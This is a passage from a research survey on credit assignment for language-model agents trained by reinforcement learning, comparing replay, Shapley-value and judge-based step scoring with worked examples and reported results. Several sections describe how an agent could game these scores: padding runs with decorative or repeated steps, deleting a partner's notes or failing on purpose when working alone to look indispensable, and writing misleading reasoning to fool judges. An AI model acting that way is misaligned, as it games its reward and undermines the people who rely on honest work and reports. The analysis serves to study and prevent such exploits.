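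With a limit of 512 tokens per message, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO. Much of the gain at this limit may come from learning to finish in time rather than from better credit assignment. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model already scored 88.5%, and C3 raised this only to 89.5%.

### Separating a step from later luck

When a method replays a step, the policy also remakes all its later choices. Suppose a method compares one real run containing the check with one new run from the same point without it. If each run succeeds 90% of the time, they disagree by chance 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. In those cases the check gets +1 or −1 equally often, so its average score is zero, but any single score can be badly wrong.

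Shah describes how this can misdiagnose failures. Suppose an agent first restates the question, which has no effect, then skips the research and guesses wrong. If the tool replays the restatement, the policy gets another chance to do the research, so success rises from zero in the observed run to perhaps 0.45, and the restatement appears to have caused the failure.

Shah's remedy, a "point-of-commitment" rule, assigns blame to the latest step where choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. In a test case with a known cause, the rule found the right step. It may work less well when the last step involves luck. If a fresh guess at the final answer would be right 20% of the time, replaying that step also helps, and with enough runs the difference becomes statistically clear. The rule would then assign blame to the guess rather than to the decision to skip the research.

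*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces the luck itself by reusing random numbers. One exact way to sample from a language model is to add a random number to each candidate token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the search engine and the grader are deterministic, these random numbers and the model's choices determine the whole run. The method, TWICE, draws a new action for one turn but reuses the original random numbers in every later turn. It assigns the numbers by turn and line, so a longer or shorter replacement doesn't shift all the later numbers.

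If the replaced step made no difference, the new run tends to unfold like the old one and end in the same result. Surio and colleagues prove that the credit stays unbiased however well the two runs match, and that its variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. They measured an average ρ of 0.57. At that level, the comparison for the check would show a false effect about 8% of the time instead of 18%.

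To test the scores, they estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions, using 128 runs per decision. Among decisions with a noticeable effect, TWICE's credit had the wrong sign 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the method in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, which uses fresh random numbers, and 31.8% for GRPO.

Part of this improvement comes from TWICE producing more ties. In training, 71% of its comparisons were tied, compared with 48% with fresh random numbers. TWICE produced the right sign less often overall, in about 22% of comparisons instead of 30%. But among comparisons that weren't tied, its sign was right about three times in four, compared with fewer than three in five with fresh random numbers.

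Training on these scores raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 37.4% under GRPO to 42.7% with a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 46.5% with a 7-billion-parameter one. TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because doubling GRPO's attempts raised the smaller model only to 38.1%. The smaller model still reached 41.2% when fresh random numbers replaced the shared ones, which suggests that most of the gain comes from replay and a smaller part from sharing random numbers.

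*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* reports a gain of 5.0 points over GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, when both methods had the same running time.

### Can a decorative step earn credit?

If the replay is accurate, confident wording, stock phrases or restating the goal won't raise a useless step's score. The score depends only on how often the run succeeds, and the check leaves that rate at 0.9. Splitting the lookup into five queries doesn't raise the total score either, because the five scores still add up to the total rise in the chance of success.

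A decorative step can get a positive score under replay, but training need not encourage it. Suppose an agent that already has the fact it needs succeeds 90% of the time, unless it talks itself out of the fact. It does that 30% of the time, and then succeeds only half the time. Its average success rate from that point is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. A decorative check that leaves the success rate at 0.9 therefore scores 0.9 − 0.78 = 0.12. Answering at once also scores 0.12, so training doesn't favour one over the other.

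As with plain outcome rewards, an agent that already runs checks just to look careful has no incentive to stop unless steps are penalized. When Surio and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.05 per search, agents trained with TWICE made 1.92 searches per question, compared with 2.41 under GRPO, and also earned a higher total score.

Predicted counterfactuals are easier to fool because a critic that reads the agent's text may learn that confidently worded checks tend to appear in successful runs, and then reward the wording. *COSAC* avoids judging style by fitting a simple model in which each agent's action adds a fixed amount to the team's reward, then using this model to estimate the reward other actions would have produced. In tests with language models on science questions, it lost 17% less reward during training than the best competing method without a critic.

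But effects don't add up when one step is a backup for another. If we apply the same model to the example, and all four combinations of lookup and search are equally common, the best fit gives the lookup and the search 0.35 each. The model then predicts that a search after a lookup will add 0.35, when it adds nothing. And if the agent performs the check in exactly the runs where it did the lookup, the model can't separate their effects and splits the credit between them. Deshmukh and colleagues can also include effects for pairs of actions, which would fix the first problem but not the second.

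A poor substitute for the deleted step can also create false credit. Suppose a method replaces the check with a blank message, which confuses the agent and lowers success to 0.7, so the check scores 0.2. Answering at once can't be scored the same way, because deleting the final answer leaves nothing to grade, which is why Li and colleagues don't use deletion for their Solver. If the answer gets its ordinary advantage of zero instead, training favours the check by 0.2. The false credit would be harmless only if both options could be measured against the same blank.

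Using only a few samples adds noise to the scores, but this favours useless steps only if a method discards the negative scores that arise by chance. If the method raises negative scores to zero, the check scores +1 in 9% of single comparisons and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.09.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) use a similarly lopsided rule in *CausalFlow*, which looks for the steps that caused a failure. A language model proposes three replacements for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. If each replacement had a 20% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the original step, a step that didn't cause the failure would still be counted as responsible 49% of the time. For example, a replacement for a useless check might succeed because it contains the right answer. On three of the four benchmarks, *CausalFlow* predicts the outcome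 instead of rerunning the agent, which adds another source of error.

### Can an agent profit by becoming indispensable?

A deletion score can rise because a contribution gets better or because the other agents do worse without it. Suppose the Thinker and Solver succeed together 90% of the time, and the Solver succeeds alone 60% of the time. The Thinker's average score is then 0.3. If the Solver's solo success rate fell to 30% while the team's stayed at 90%, the Thinker's score would double to 0.6.

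Under CCPO, the Thinker has no direct incentive to cause this fall. The Solver never sees the Thinker's message in its solo attempts, so nothing the Thinker writes can change their result. Suppose one message leads to joint success 90% of the time and another 70%:

| Solver's success alone | Score for the better message | Score for the worse message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
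| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The lower solo result raises both scores equally, so it has no effect on which message training favours.

The Solver could still become dependent on the Thinker by accident, because it gets little practice working alone if it always receives good reasoning. Li and colleagues add the solo result to the Solver's own reward, but give it less weight when the Thinker has been helpful. In this example, if joint and solo results are independent, that weight would drop from about 0.37 to 0.25 as the Solver became more dependent. The solo result also carries no information about how good a joint answer was, so it can protect the Solver's skill only if the reward also trains the Solver's solo answers.

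The experiments show little sign that the Solver depends on the Thinker. Removing the Thinker after training lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.6 points across three models. Comparing the Solver's solo accuracy before and after training would be more informative.

Other designs would reward dependence directly. Suppose the Thinker and Solver share a folder of notes, and the "solo" attempt starts from the folder as the Thinker left it. The Thinker could delete useful notes, lowering solo success to 0.3 and raising its own score from 0.3 to 0.6. Its score would still rise if this also lowered joint success to 0.7, because 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Similarly, if one model writes both the joint and solo answers and receives the gap between them as its reward for both, it can increase that reward by failing on purpose when it works alone.

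Scoring by deletion within a single run also rewards fragile plans. Suppose the agent sends the lookup's result to a file without reading it, then opens the file during the check. Deleting either step now removes the fact, so each scores 0.7. If the agent spreads the work over five steps and needs every one, it can score 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 in total with the same 90% success rate. An agent that finds the fact twice, in case one source fails, scores 0 for each of those steps.

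Replay doesn't have this problem. Suppose the agent forgets to open the file 10% of the time. Sending the result to the file then lowers the agent's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, so replay scores that step 0.07 lower than displaying the result. Opening the file later scores 0.07, which only makes up for the earlier loss.

### A case with language-model agents

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) studies a game in which each agent must choose the best safe option in its own case, but one option is secretly unsafe and only the agent's partner can find out which. To help, the partner must pay for a query and give up a separate reward.

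Some models followed their incentives closely. When Malenfant varied the querying agent's share of the team's reward, GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when the share was just below the break-even point for a query and always queried when it was just above.

An automatic prompt optimizer then adjusted the prompts to raise the team's score. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but agents queried at only 0.3% of opportunities, down from 51.1%. The optimized prompts encoded a pattern in the game, where the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. Malenfant designed a method called CREDIT to favour prompts that lead agents to make useful queries.

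CREDIT compares the game's score with and without a query, across several versions of a case that look identical but have different unsafe options. The query's credit is its smallest gain across these versions, or zero if that gain is negative. This makes it hard for a query to earn credit by luck, but it appears to reward making the agents dependent on the query. The optimizer chooses the prompts that govern the agents both with and without a warning, so the no-query score is not an independent baseline.

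The game's payoffs show how this could happen. When both agents query and choose correctly, the game scores 0.55. In the comparison run, one agent skips its query and takes the separate reward, so its partner gets no warning:

- If the partner guesses between the two options that might be correct, it is right in some versions. The comparison run then scores 0.775, which is more than 0.55, so the query earns nothing.
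- If the partner always picks a third option, which is never correct, the comparison run scores 0.20 in every version. The query earns 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35.

CREDIT ranks its best prompts by the average of the worst game score and this credit. A prompt that makes unwarned agents choose badly would score 0.45 instead of 0.275, even though the agents play no better when they query.

Malenfant reports that agents with CREDIT's prompts kept relying on queries when the pattern of unsafe options changed. This was the method's goal, but agents that could no longer choose well without a warning would also rely on queries. Comparing how well unwarned agents choose before and after optimization would distinguish the two explanations.

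## Scoring steps by their Shapley value

Deleting one step at a time gave the lookup and the search no credit, because each was a backup for the other. The Shapley value avoids this by also considering versions of the run that lack several steps at once. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The Shapley value gives no credit to the useless check but does credit redundant work, and an agent can sometimes increase that credit by repeating itself.

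### The formula and its axioms

In Shapley's theory, the members of the group are players and any subset of them is a coalition. When developers apply the theory to a single trajectory, the players are its steps, or segments of its text, and a coalition is a version of the run that keeps only some of them. A value function v gives each coalition a number, such as the chance of success with only those steps.

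Imagine starting with an empty run and adding the steps one at a time in a random order. Each step raises or lowers v by some amount when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain step i, and n is the number of steps. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i.

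In the worked example, v is 0.2 with neither the lookup nor the search, and 0.9 with either one or both. Whichever joins first adds 0.7 and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.35. The check never changes v, so it gets 0.

These orders don't have to match the order in which the agent ran the steps. The search can join before the lookup even though the agent ran it afterwards, so the search gets 0.35 here when its true advantage is zero.

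The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** The credits add up to the value of the full run minus the value of the empty one. Here, 0.35 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.9 − 0.2.
- **Symmetry:** Two steps that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- **Null player:** A step that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** If the grade is the sum of two grades, such as one for accuracy and one for speed, a step's credit is the sum of its credits under each.

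Calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible for long runs because n steps form 2ⁿ coalitions. A run of 50 steps has more than a quadrillion coalitions, so practical methods either sample them or use a formula that requires less computation.

### Repeating a step

Suppose the agent runs the same web search twice. Three steps can then supply the fact, and each joins first in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.7 / 3 = 0.233. The lookup's credit falls by a third, and the two searches together get 0.467.

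The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value from the study of voting power, averages a step's contribution over all coalitions of the other steps with equal weight. Unlike the Shapley value, it does not satisfy efficiency, but it keeps the combined credit of two steps unchanged when they are merged into one. The deletion score is also called leave-one-out.

| Steps in the run | Shapley: lookup | Shapley: all searches | Banzhaf: lookup | Banzhaf: all searches | Leave-one-out: any step |
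|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, one search, check | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Lookup, two searches, check | 0.233 | 0.467 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Lookup, three searches, check | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0 |

Under Banzhaf, repeating the search once leaves the searches' combined credit unchanged, and repeating it again lowers that credit. But the lookup's credit falls more than it does under Shapley, so the searches' share of the total grows just as fast. If a method rescales Banzhaf credits to add up to 0.7 again, the two searches together get 0.467, the same as under Shapley.

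*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that a player never loses Shapley payoff by copying itself if two conditions hold. The game must be submodular, meaning a player never adds more to a large coalition than to a smaller one contained in it. A copy must also add nothing to a coalition that already includes the original or another copy. The worked example meets both conditions.

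Only the first copy to join a coalition earns anything, and the first of two copies tends to join earlier than a single player would. In a submodular game, a player that joins earlier adds at least as much. In one of their examples, a player adds 3 to an empty coalition, 2 on average to a coalition of one, and 1 to a coalition of two. Its Shapley payoff is the average of these amounts, 2. If the player is copied once, the weights on the three amounts shift from one third each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the two copies' combined payoff is 7/3. Each further copy raises the total by less, and the total approaches what the player adds to an empty coalition, which is 0.7 for the search in the worked example.

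Rewording the copies to disguise them makes little difference to these results. Han and colleagues show that if a reworded copy adds at most a small amount ε once another copy is present, k reworded copies gain at most (k + 1) × ε more than exact ones.

The theorem doesn't cover steps that only help when combined, which are common in agent work. Suppose the agent must find a customer's ID and then use it to fetch an address. Success is 0.9 with both steps and 0.2 otherwise, so each step gets 0.35. If the agent finds the ID twice, the address query comes after at least one ID search in two thirds of the possible orders, so it gets 0.467. The two ID searches share the remaining 0.233, a third less than the single search got.

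### When one policy owns every step

A player in Han and colleagues' theorem collects the payoffs of all its copies and doesn't care what other players lose. But an agent trained alone gets the credit for both the lookup and the searches. By the efficiency axiom, the credits in its run add up to 0.7 however many searches it makes, so repeating searches can't raise the total.

Training can still reward repetition, as it did padding under the equal split, because the update counts only later rewards. If the agent answers right after the lookup, the lookup keeps its 0.7 and the agent gets no further Shapley credit. If it runs the search first, the search takes 0.35 from the lookup. The update ignores that loss because the lookup is already in the past, so it favours searching. A second search receives another 0.233, and a third 0.175. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, all three searches would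 still have a positive net score.

The Banzhaf value doesn't solve this. Under it, the second search earns 0.175 and the first search loses the same amount, but that loss is also in the past by the time of the second search. The Banzhaf value's protection depends on adding up the credit for every copy, as a separate player would.

An agent trained on the Shapley value therefore has no reason to add a step that could never help, such as the check, but it does have a reason to find the same fact again in another source. This may be welcome if sources are unreliable, though in that case consulting the second source has some true advantage and wouldn't need the extra credit.

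When team members keep their own pay, copying can increase what a member earns. In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), self-interested language-model agents negotiate payments based on Shapley values. In one game, an agent loses 1 by pulling a lever that lets another escape and collect 10. Together they gain 9, and neither gains anything alone, so each should end up with 4.5. The agent that escapes therefore pays the other 5.5.

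An agent would gain by posing as two agents if its work could substitute for someone else's, as the search can for the lookup. In the escape game, posing as two would lower the lever-puller's total from 4.5 to 3 if the second identity carried no penalty, because the game needs both roles.

*Shapley-Coop* also shows how easily an implementation can lose the Shapley value's properties. Its formula for settling payments after a task uses the same number for every coalition, namely the team's reward minus its reward without the agent. Averaging over coalitions leaves that number unchanged, so the formula reduces to leave-one-out. In the escape game, it would assign each agent the full 9.

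Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose Shapley credit for training teams of language models and argue that it discourages duplication, because an agent that repeats another's work earns almost nothing. But the symmetry of Shapley values requires equal credit for two agents whose work is interchangeable, and the repeated search in the example gets as much as the lookup. Their design, which they haven't tested in experiments, then has a judge divide each agent's credit among its messages. The judge could give a repeated message less credit, but the difference would go to the same agent's other messages.

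### SCAR: grading fragments of text

In SCAR, the reward-splitting method of Cao and colleagues, the players are single tokens in short texts, grammatical phrases in medium ones and sentences in long ones. To value a coalition, SCAR keeps its parts in their original positions, fills the gaps with blank spaces and scores the result with the reward model. The model being trained then receives each part's credit at the point where that part ends.

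SCAR saves computation by using Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players in nested groups. To score a part, it tries combinations within that part's own group but includes or excludes every other group as a whole. The number of reward-model queries then grows with the square of the number of parts instead of doubling with each added part.

Cao and colleagues tested whether it mattered where credit was placed by comparing SCAR with a method that spreads the score evenly over all tokens. The figures are average reward-model scores on test data over five training runs.

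| Task | Policy | Score at the end only | Spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the score evenly helped much less than SCAR and made instruction-following worse, so the gains don't come only from giving the model more frequent rewards. LLM judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its responses to instructions 56.3%. These improvements are smaller than expected from the reward-model scores, but they make it less likely that the model only learned to raise its reward-model score.

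Scoring agent steps is harder because people normally train reward models on complete texts, and a reward model may score an unfamiliar fragment too highly. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to any transcript with the lookup and 0.2 to an empty one. It gives 0.6 to a transcript that contains only the check, because the confident wording sounds convincing when there is nothing to compare it with. The check then adds 0.4 if it is added before the lookup and nothing if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. The lookup gets 0.5. Removing the check from the real transcript wouldn't change the score, so the check's credit comes entirely from a fragment that the agent never submitted.

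Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR assumes a reward model can score partial text sensibly, which may not suit graders that only check a final answer. With such a grader, blanking out the lookup wouldn't change the answer the agent wrote afterwards, so the answer text would get all the credit. They say that v should ideally be computed by keeping the chosen parts and having the policy write the rest again, which would bring SCAR closer to replay but take far more compute.

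The way SCAR divides a text also affects the credit. Suppose the lookup's result runs over two sentences and each is a separate player. If the agent needs both sentences to learn the fact, they get 0.233 together and the search gets 0.467. If each sentence states the whole fact, they get 0.467 together and the search gets 0.233. An agent could exploit this by repeating a fact in several short sentences, each stating it in full.

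Grouping could prevent this. If both searches belonged to one group, their Owen values would add up to 0.35 and the lookup would keep 0.35, so repeating the search would earn no extra credit. But SCAR groups text by structure, not meaning, so a repeated fact in a different paragraph would usually be in a different group.

### SHARP: Shapley in name

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner, which assigns subtasks, and workers, which use tools to carry them out. One model plays all the roles. Each role's reward combines the team's final grade, a bonus for valid tool calls and a "Shapley-based" credit.

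The paper gives the full Shapley formula but then replaces it with a single leave-one-out comparison. It masks one worker's contribution, keeps everything else the same and takes the difference in the final grade. Repetition therefore gets no credit, but the method loses the Shapley value's main benefit, which is dividing credit between steps that support each other.

SHARP raises workers' negative credits to zero, then gives the planner the average of all its workers' credits. An idle worker lowers this average, so the planner has a reason not to assign pointless subtasks. But a harmful worker lowers it no more than an idle one does. Backup plans also score badly. A planner that sends one worker to find the fact gets credit in proportion to 0.7, while a planner that sends two gets 0.

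With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SHARP averaged 32.56% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81% for MATPO, which trains a similar team but gives every member the same reward. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, accuracy was 47.00% without the extra credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% for the workers only and 50.76% for both. On FRAMES, another benchmark, SHARP led MATPO by only 0.19 points.

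Most worker calls in SHARP made no difference when masked. After training, 12.96% of calls had positive credit, up from 11.03%, and 4.40% had negative credit, down from 5.48%, which leaves about 83% with zero credit. Much of the work could be redundant or neutral, as *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests, but leave-one-out also gives zero credit to useful workers with a backup and to good workers in a run that would have failed anyway.

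### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, measure coalitions by running the task again. The players are the agent's actions, and leaving one out means replacing it with a default action:

1. The method takes a finished run and picks a random set of steps to replace.
2. It restarts from the same initial state. At each chosen step, it draws an action from a default policy.
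3. At every other step, it repeats the original action if the situation is still the same as in the original run. Otherwise, the current policy chooses again.
4. If both the situation and the action match the original, the method also reuses what happened next, including any luck.
5. It compares the new result with the original one and uses the difference to update the credit of every step at once.

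The method mostly samples very small or very large sets, which carry the most weight in the Shapley formula. During training, the default policy is the current policy.

With this default, the steps in the worked example get their true advantages on average, 0.45 for the lookup and 0 for the other two, as they did under replay. When the method replaces the lookup, it doesn't keep the original search as a backup, because the run has already changed by the time the agent reaches that search. A repeated search would also get 0.

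For language-model agents, the method has a different weakness, which is that it shrinks the scores of late steps. A step can earn credit only if the method replaces it before any earlier step, because replacing an earlier step takes the run off its original path. A small game may return to the same situation later, but a transcript with different text never does. In a random order of replacement, the tenth step comes before all nine earlier ones only a tenth of the time, so on average it gets a tenth of its true advantage, and the fiftieth gets a fiftieth. The reduction is the same for every action available at that point, so it doesn't favour useless steps, but the agent would learn very slowly from its late decisions.

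This also casts doubt on one of the paper's theoretical results. Li, Lee and Bareinboim state that crediting each action with its own Shapley value gives the same average update as the ordinary return. Their proof replaces each action's own credit with the sum of all credits in the run, so it supports the claim for the total but not for the separate credits, which shrink for later steps.

The choice of default action can change which steps get credit. In DoorKey, a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the default was a random action, credit was almost even across the steps, since a mistake anywhere could ruin the run. When the default was a navigator that takes the shortest path and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost nothing, because the navigator would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key, unlocking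 the door and the moves in the first room shared the credit equally.

A default that differs from the policy causes another problem in training. The method also uses the default for some of the later steps, so an action's score partly measures how well the action would work out if the default policy took over. For example, if random default actions might delete the agent's notes, keeping a second copy of the fact would look valuable even if the agent never deletes anything.

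The experiments used small environments and no language models. In one, the agent took 100 actions, the first of which was a choice between a branch where the last action decided the reward and a branch where a coin flip did. Several older methods did as well or better without added noise, but with noise the new method beat all ten alternatives, including RUDDER, COCOA and the original hindsight method. It needed one simulated run for each real run, but learned in a quarter of the episodes or fewer.

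In another environment, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting a smaller immediate reward at each one. All the methods started with one successful run in memory. The older methods failed by 15 steps. The new one still worked on longer chains, though less reliably on the longest, and it succeeded only when it also replayed past runs with large credits more often. It used 16 simulated runs for each real one, so it needed fewer episodes but not less simulation overall.

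The method also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, as the other replay methods do.

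## Do the scores find the steps that mattered?

The formulas show how an agent could exploit a score, but not how often the score is accurate on real runs. Researchers have tested this by comparing scores with executed replay, asking judges to find planted errors, and moving credit to the wrong steps to see whether training gets worse. The scores they tested match the effects of steps only loosely, but several of the methods still raise success rates.

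### Replay as a yardstick

Nobody has a list of the steps that truly mattered in a real run, so an audit has to build its own reference. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang did this for ALFWorld, the simulated household, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that stayed fixed throughout. Zhang took 172 turns from 43 recorded runs, restored the situation before each turn, and ran the task to its end with the original action and with each of four alternatives. The reference value of a turn is

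success rate with the original action − average success rate with the four alternatives

Zhang ran 16 continuations for each action, then repeated the procedure with new random seeds. This gave two independent "banks" and 172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations in total. If replay at this depth is a good measure, the two banks should agree.

They agreed much better on the size of effects than on their order. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.736, while the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rankings, was 0.330. A few turns with large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when many turns with effects near zero change rank at random. This probably happened here, because only 3 of the 172 turns in the second bank had an effect clearly different from zero.

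In the worked example, replay at this depth would easily detect the lookup, which beats other openings by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. But a success rate of 0.9 measured over 16 runs has a standard error of about 0.075, so replay couldn't distinguish a check that adds 0.05 to the success rate from one that adds nothing.

The order was more stable within a single run, which is what matters for methods that compare a run's steps with each other. Of the 150 pairs of turns from the same run with no tie in either bank, 103 had the same order in both banks. Another 108 pairs had a tie in at least one bank.

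### How well two scores agree with replay

Zhang compared replay with two kinds of step score. One adapted HCAPO's hindsight score, and the other was a grade of −1, 0 or 1 from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. For each run, Zhang calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the replay values, which came from an earlier set of replays with three continuations per action.

The judge's median correlation with replay was 0.114, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.168. This agreement is weak but, based on a permutation test, very unlikely to be due to chance. The HCAPO-style score had a median of 0.019, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.081, so it may not agree with replay at all. These results don't show that the judge is better, because the two medians come from different sets of runs.

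The true agreement may be higher than these figures, because values from three continuations are noisy. Across the 172 turns, those values had a rank correlation of just 0.063 with the values from one of the deeper banks, so even a perfect score would agree poorly with them.

Comparing the scores with the deeper bank didn't settle the question. For the judge, the calculation was possible on only 13 runs, partly because the judge has three possible grades and often gives all four turns of a run the same one. The median for those runs was 0.775, with an interval from 0 to 0.775. It was also 0.775 against the three-continuation values, so the difference from 0.114 comes from the different set of runs, not from deeper replay. The HCAPO-style score had a median of 0.200 on 23 runs, with an interval from −0.316 to 0.600.

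The agreement could also come from a general preference for certain kinds of steps, rather than an understanding of causes. If picking up objects usually matters in household tasks, a judge that favours any step where the agent picks something up will partly agree with replay. Zhang notes that the test can't distinguish this preference from a judgment about the particular step.

### Choosing where to change a failed run

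A score could still help find where a failed run went wrong. Zhang tested this on 30 failures. For each, Zhang picked the lowest-scoring of the four turns, then chose the alternative action that had succeeded most often in the first bank. Zhang took the success rates from the second bank so that lucky results in the first could not inflate them.

| How Zhang chose the turn | Success, original action again | Success, alternative action | Gain in points |
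|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.8% | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| Lowest HCAPO-style score | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.5 |
| Lowest confidence | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.5 |
| Lowest judge score | 5.4% | 10.4% | 5.0 |

Changing the action at the turn with the lowest HCAPO-style score raised the success rate by 8.54 points over repeating the original action there (interval 0.6 to 20.6). But this gain depends on the alternative action as well as the choice of turn. To isolate the choice of turn, Zhang compared this success rate with the rate from changing the action at a random turn. The lowest-scoring turn had an advantage of 3.33 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3), and the turn chosen by the judge had an advantage of 3.54 points (interval 0 to 9.0). The scores may help find the right turn, but 30 failures are too few to tell.

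The "lowest confidence" row uses no hindsight. It picks the turn where the policy gave its own words the lowest probability. It picked the same turn as the HCAPO-style score in 23 of the 30 failures, and the gain was the same. When Zhang removed the outcome and the final observation from the HCAPO-style prompt, recovery didn't change (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −0.6 to 0.6). In a later test on the same failures, with many more turns to choose from, hindsight changed recovery by −0.8 points, with a wider interval of −5.0 to 3.1.

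These results fit the earlier finding that HCAPO's score largely measures how predictable a step is. If that finding holds, giving the model the run's outcome adds little information beyond the policy's own probabilities.

Zhang also ran a small training experiment, close to the comparison missing from HCAPO's own tests. Two copies of a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model received six more updates with HCAPO-style credit. One copy's scores used full hindsight, while the other's used a prompt with the words "not available" in place of the hindsight information. Before these updates, both copies solved the same 77 of 128 test tasks. After three updates, the copy with hindsight solved 72 and the other solved 70. After six, they solved 70 and 72, respectively.

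This result is no evidence that hindsight helped, but the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. It used one random seed and very few updates. In the copy with hindsight, only 7 of the 96 groups of attempts varied in reward, and only about 9% of the steps received any step credit. The interval for the final difference runs from −10.2 to 7.0 points.

### Judges looking for planted errors

Planting an error in a run avoids the problem of a noisy reference, because the faulty step is known. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) used 311 runs of a text-game agent from the Who&When Pro benchmark. Each run has 30 steps, and the benchmark's creators had inserted an error into one of them. A judge read each run and tried to identify the faulty step.

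GPT-4.1 picked the right step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, so the judges clearly got useful information from the runs. They were still wrong in about two runs out of five, usually because they picked a step that came too late. This happened in 87 of GPT-4.1's 128 wrong answers and 105 of Claude Sonnet 5's 133, and both judges' late picks were typically 8 steps late.

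A training method that used these judgments would often punish a reasonable response to an earlier mistake and leave the mistake itself unpunished. The judges were especially bad at spotting repetition. In 53 runs, the planted error was a loop, and the agent's text usually included the words "repetitive loop". GPT-4.1 found 8 of these errors and Claude Sonnet 5 found 10, although both found about two thirds of the other planted errors.

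The judges relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Without it, accuracy fell to 15.1% for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 and to 10.6% for o3. That is a concern if agents learn to write misleading reasoning. But rewording the reasoning at the faulty step, while keeping its claims, changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Adding plausible reasoning to the steps after the error lowered accuracy by about 4 points for GPT-4.1 and about 9 for Claude Sonnet 5. Xu and Gao did not test what happens when an agent misdescribes a useless step, as the agent in the worked example does with its check.

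Training a judge on planted errors can make it look much better than it is. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. But in these runs the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step, because of how the benchmark's creators inserted the errors. When Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning after that point, the fine-tuned judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. A simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation also found all 311 errors, so a judge can score perfectly on this benchmark without comparing steps.

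The untrained judges also seem able to find mistakes that agents make on their own. In 55 such failures from another benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 found the first faulty turn 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a word-based classifier.

### When luck earns credit

GiGPO compares the real outcomes of different runs that passed through the same state, so it doesn't rely on a judge's guesses. But it may have only a handful of runs to compare. In an example from *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), eight attempts reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and succeeds.

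The average result is 7/8 = 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. If we ignore the discount for later rewards, GiGPO gives each success (1 − 0.875)/0.33 = +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. The update therefore favours action B, which was tried only once, because B gets +0.38 while the seven attempts with action A average −0.05.

This seems closer to noise than bias, though Li and colleagues call it a bias. If B succeeds half the time, it will fail in half of such groups and get −1.73 in each, assuming A again succeeds six times out of seven. B's average credit is then about −0.68, so luck doesn't earn a useless step credit on average. But an update based on one group can still make a lucky step more common, and this gets more likely as training goes on. In their experiment, the share of states with such uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% because the policy settled on certain actions and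 tried the others only occasionally.

Their method, ECPO (Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization), makes two corrections. The first pulls each action's average result towards the average for the state, and pulls hardest on actions with few attempts:

adjusted result = (n × action's average + 2 × state's average) / (n + 2)

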